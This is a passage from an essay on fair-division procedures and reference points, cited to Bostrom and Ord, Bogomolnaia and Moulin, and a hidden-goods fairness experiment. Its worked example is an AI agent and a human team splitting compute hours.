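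The argument is weaker when one party's gain is another's loss. Suppose a fault is about to reduce the agent's share from 30% of the original hours to 20%, and the operator moves 10% from the team to make up for it. When engineers repair the fault, the agent will have 40% and the team 60% unless the operator moves the hours back. Returning the hours benefits the team, whereas poisoning the water would benefit nobody, so the operator can approve of both the loan and its return without bias.

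The example also shows the two meanings of "status quo" that Bostrom and Ord distinguish, the present value (30%) and the value if nobody intervenes (40%). Recusal has the same ambiguity when a schedule lapses each month, because somebody must then act to keep the present shares.

In *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, Clarke (2016) argues that the reversal test needs modifying and is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord think. He also argues that defenders of the status quo can meet the burden of proof in a way Bostrom and Ord overlooked.

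### Whether every complete procedure has a reference point

A more general argument is that no design can remove the reference point. Call a procedure complete if it produces an allocation whatever the parties report. Such a procedure must produce one even if the parties report nothing informative, for example because they fill in their forms at random. The reports can't justify that allocation, so its authority must come from the rules or from something the rules refer to, such as present holdings. Therefore every complete procedure contains a reference point.

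Whether the conclusion follows depends on what "reference point" means. It could be the procedure's output without information, the minimum that each party can secure, or the standard that people use to justify the procedure. The argument establishes only that the first of these exists. If the machines stand idle whenever nobody submits a usable report, this output is zero for both tasks. Few people would call that a fair division, whereas a reference allocation is one that people treat as neutral.

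The table lists these three things separately for each procedure. With blinding, the "reports" are the task descriptions, which are uninformative if they are identical.

| Procedure | Output without information | Guaranteed minimum | Standard that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide-and-choose | Depends on how the cutter cuts | 50 for each task | No envy between parties with equal claims |
| Recusal, present schedule continues | 30 and 70 | 30 and 70 | Respect for present holdings |
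| Recusal, stand-in decides | The stand-in's idea of a normal division | None, unless the operator sets one | The decider has no stake |
| Impartial rule for four or more parties | Equal shares, if blanks count as equal opinions | None | The parties' opinions of each other |
| Blinding, largest total | Depends on the tie-breaking rule | 20 for the agent's task and 40 for the team's, except in a tie | Every point counts equally |
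| Blinding, largest smaller share | 50 and 50 | 50 for each task | The worse-off task has priority |

(The 20 in the fifth row is what the agent's task would get from the slow hours if the other task valued fast hours even more than it does. The 40 is what the team's task would get from the fast hours in the opposite situation. Both figures assume that each task scores the pool at 100.)

The output without information often differs from the guaranteed minimum, but the two are connected. Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2024), in *Tight Guarantees in the Commons*, study rules that treat everyone symmetrically and share out a total that depends on one number from each party, such as its effort or need. Each party can work out the least and the most it could receive, whatever numbers the others have. If all *n* parties have the same number, each gets 1/*n* of the total, so that share must lie between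 the least and the most. An auditor who runs a symmetric procedure with identical reports therefore learns that the procedure cannot guarantee any party with that report more than the result.

Bogomolnaia and Moulin point out that a maximum on how much one party can take protects the others. Divide-and-choose sets a minimum for each party but only a loose maximum. In the compute case, the agent could get up to 90 points as an informed cutter if the team wanted only slow hours.

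Choosing a maximum brings in another reference point. Suppose the agent and the team jointly own one fast machine, which is worth 80 credits to the agent and 40 to the team. The efficient result is for the agent to take it and compensate the team. Each can be sure of half of its own valuation, 40 credits for the agent and 20 for the team, which leaves 20 to divide. Bogomolnaia and Moulin show that the lowest workable maximums in such a problem all depend on a benchmark price. If the benchmark is between 40 and 80 credits, the agent has to pay the team half of it. A benchmark of 40 leaves the agent with 60 credits' worth and the team with 20, while a benchmark of 80 leaves each with 40. The parties' valuations don't determine which benchmark to use. Bogomolnaia and Moulin describe their search for the best guarantees as "seemingly neutral", and note that it often ends with a benchmark from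 outside the problem.

The general argument also applies to incomplete procedures once we include whatever happens to the leftovers, because that makes the procedure complete. For example, the three-party impartial rule leaves some hours unassigned, and some rules for awarding a prize may choose nobody.

Divide-and-choose is a more awkward case because cutting and choosing are themselves a kind of report. An agent that knows nothing about the team might halve everything, which gives each task 50 points, or put every hour in one pile, which gives one task 100 points and the other nothing. The usual instructions also don't cover what happens if the agent refuses to cut. So divide-and-choose guarantees each party a minimum, but it has no single fixed output without information, and it is incomplete until someone adds a default.

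The justifying standard is the hardest of the three to find in the rules, because people can use the same rules for different reasons. One operator might publish an equal split as the default because she thinks the two tasks have equal claims, and another because it is easy to check. Both procedures give 50 points to each task, but only the first operator is committed to calling 60 points self-favouring. An auditor can find the output and the minimum by experiment, but has to ask the operators about the standard. Even someone who would accept any result of a fair procedure, as Rawls's gamblers do, needs a standard for fair starting conditions.

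### How moving the reference point can help

If a procedure doesn't remove the reference point, it may still put it somewhere better. One advantage is that people can choose it before they know what they stand to gain. In the first table of this section, an agent that knows its own needs would pick the informed cut, which gives its task 83.3 points, while the team would pick the honest cut, which gives its task 75. Now suppose they have to choose a procedure before learning which of the two tasks will be theirs. If each thinks the tasks are equally likely, it can average the two scores in each row. The largest total comes first at 70, followed by 66.7 for both the informed cut and the largest smaller share. The parties no longer have opposite interests, although they may still differ over how much risk to take. (The equal chances are a reference point too, and a team that expects to keep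 its 70% may not accept them.)

Choosing the rule in advance also lets the operator publish it. If the operator has announced that present holdings continue after a recusal, the team can check the scheduler's records afterwards to see whether it received its hours. Without a published rule, the team has to argue about what would have been neutral, which can't be settled from the records.

A team that agreed to equal shares in January, perhaps in return for a larger pool, has less reason to complain about them in June than a team that was only told about them. How much less depends on what would have happened if the team had refused. If the operator would have shut the machines down, agreeing to 50 points shows only that the team preferred 50 to nothing.

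Finally, moving the reference point can remove it from the interested party's control, as publishing the default does after a recusal. Otherwise, an agent could give respectable reasons for using present holdings as the reference point one month and an equal split the next.

Real procedures often have some of these advantages but not others. The US Supreme Court's rule for tied votes is public and older than most of the disputes it affects, but the litigants never agreed to it. Business partners agree to a buy-sell clause, usually before they know which of them will want to leave. But the partner who triggers the clause chooses when, and may wait until the other is short of cash.

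### How moving it can hide the choice

The case against moving the reference point is that people may stop noticing that someone chose it. A team that loses 20 points under divide-and-choose may hear that it had first pick, but that doesn't answer its complaint that its hours shouldn't have been in the pool. The more carefully the agent follows the procedure, the more unreasonable the team may seem for complaining.

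People who benefit from a reference point seem to know that it helps to make it look natural. Bostrom and Ord mention that credit card companies lobbied to have shops call the difference between their cash and card prices a "cash discount" instead of a "credit card surcharge". The prices are the same either way, but "cash discount" makes the card price the starting point, so a customer who pays by card seems to be missing a bonus rather than paying a penalty.

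A rule also repeats any mistake it contains. If an agent takes 20 points too many in one month, the loss may end when the team objects, but if a rule transfers those 20 points every month, the team loses 240 points in a year. The team may also find it harder to get a rule reconsidered than a single decision, and new members may be bound by a reference point they never discussed.

An experiment on hidden goods gives some evidence that people complain less when they can't see everything relevant to a comparison. For *Epistemic vs. Counterfactual Fairness in Allocation of Resources* (2025), Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues recruited 360 people online and had each play a pirate in twelve scenarios. In each scenario, a captain had divided nine or ten goods among three or five pirates, and the participant could keep their own bundle or swap it for another pirate's. The researchers treated a swap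 as a sign that the participant felt envy and so thought the division unfair. Participants earned a 50-cent bonus if their bundles were worth enough in total.

A third of the participants saw divisions in which any pirate's envy of another would disappear if one good were removed from the other's bundle, though pirates who envied the same bundle might need different goods removed. Another third saw divisions that met a stricter standard, where removing the same good from a bundle was enough for everyone. These two groups could see all the goods. For the last group, the researchers hid up to two goods, and the visible goods gave nobody a reason for envy. They told this group that other pirates might be hiding the missing goods or that the goods might have been discarded, but other pirates always had them.

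Participants in the hidden-goods group swapped 29% as often as those who saw divisions meeting the stricter standard, and 17% as often as those who saw divisions meeting the looser one. Some of the hidden-goods group's divisions had no hidden goods and were completely envy-free, which lowered the group's average swap rate. But even with one good hidden, participants swapped 31% as often as under the stricter standard, and with two hidden, 37% as often. When swapping would have given them a more valuable bundle, participants in the hidden-goods group still swapped only about 35% as often as those in either of the other groups.

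Hosseini and colleagues conclude that people perceive divisions with hidden goods as fairer. That may be true, but keeping a bundle is also the cautious choice for someone who doesn't know what the others contain. One participant wrote that "it seemed a no brainer to just never swap", and another called keeping the bundle the "safest bet". But caution doesn't explain why, when their own bundle was the best available, the hidden-goods group swapped about 4.5 times as often as the group with the stricter standard, who could see that they should keep theirs. Participants also took longer over scenarios with hidden goods and found them harder, so hiding goods didn't simply put them at ease.

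The compute case shows why fewer complaints needn't mean a fairer division. Suppose the team holds 30% of each kind of hour and the agent holds 70%, but the team can see only part of the agent's share, equal to 30% of the total. The two shares look equal to the team, so it has no visible reason for envy. If the scheduler reveals the other 40%, the team would rather have the agent's share, even though the division hasn't changed.

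Hosseini and colleagues hid goods, while a procedure hides a choice of rule, so the comparison is only suggestive. People who never see the alternatives to a rule may accept it because, like the participants who kept their bundles, they can't tell whether they would do better with something else. An operator could deal with this by showing the team both tables of results before asking it to agree to a procedure. The team might then refuse, and the operator would have to argue openly for 30, 50 or 80 points.
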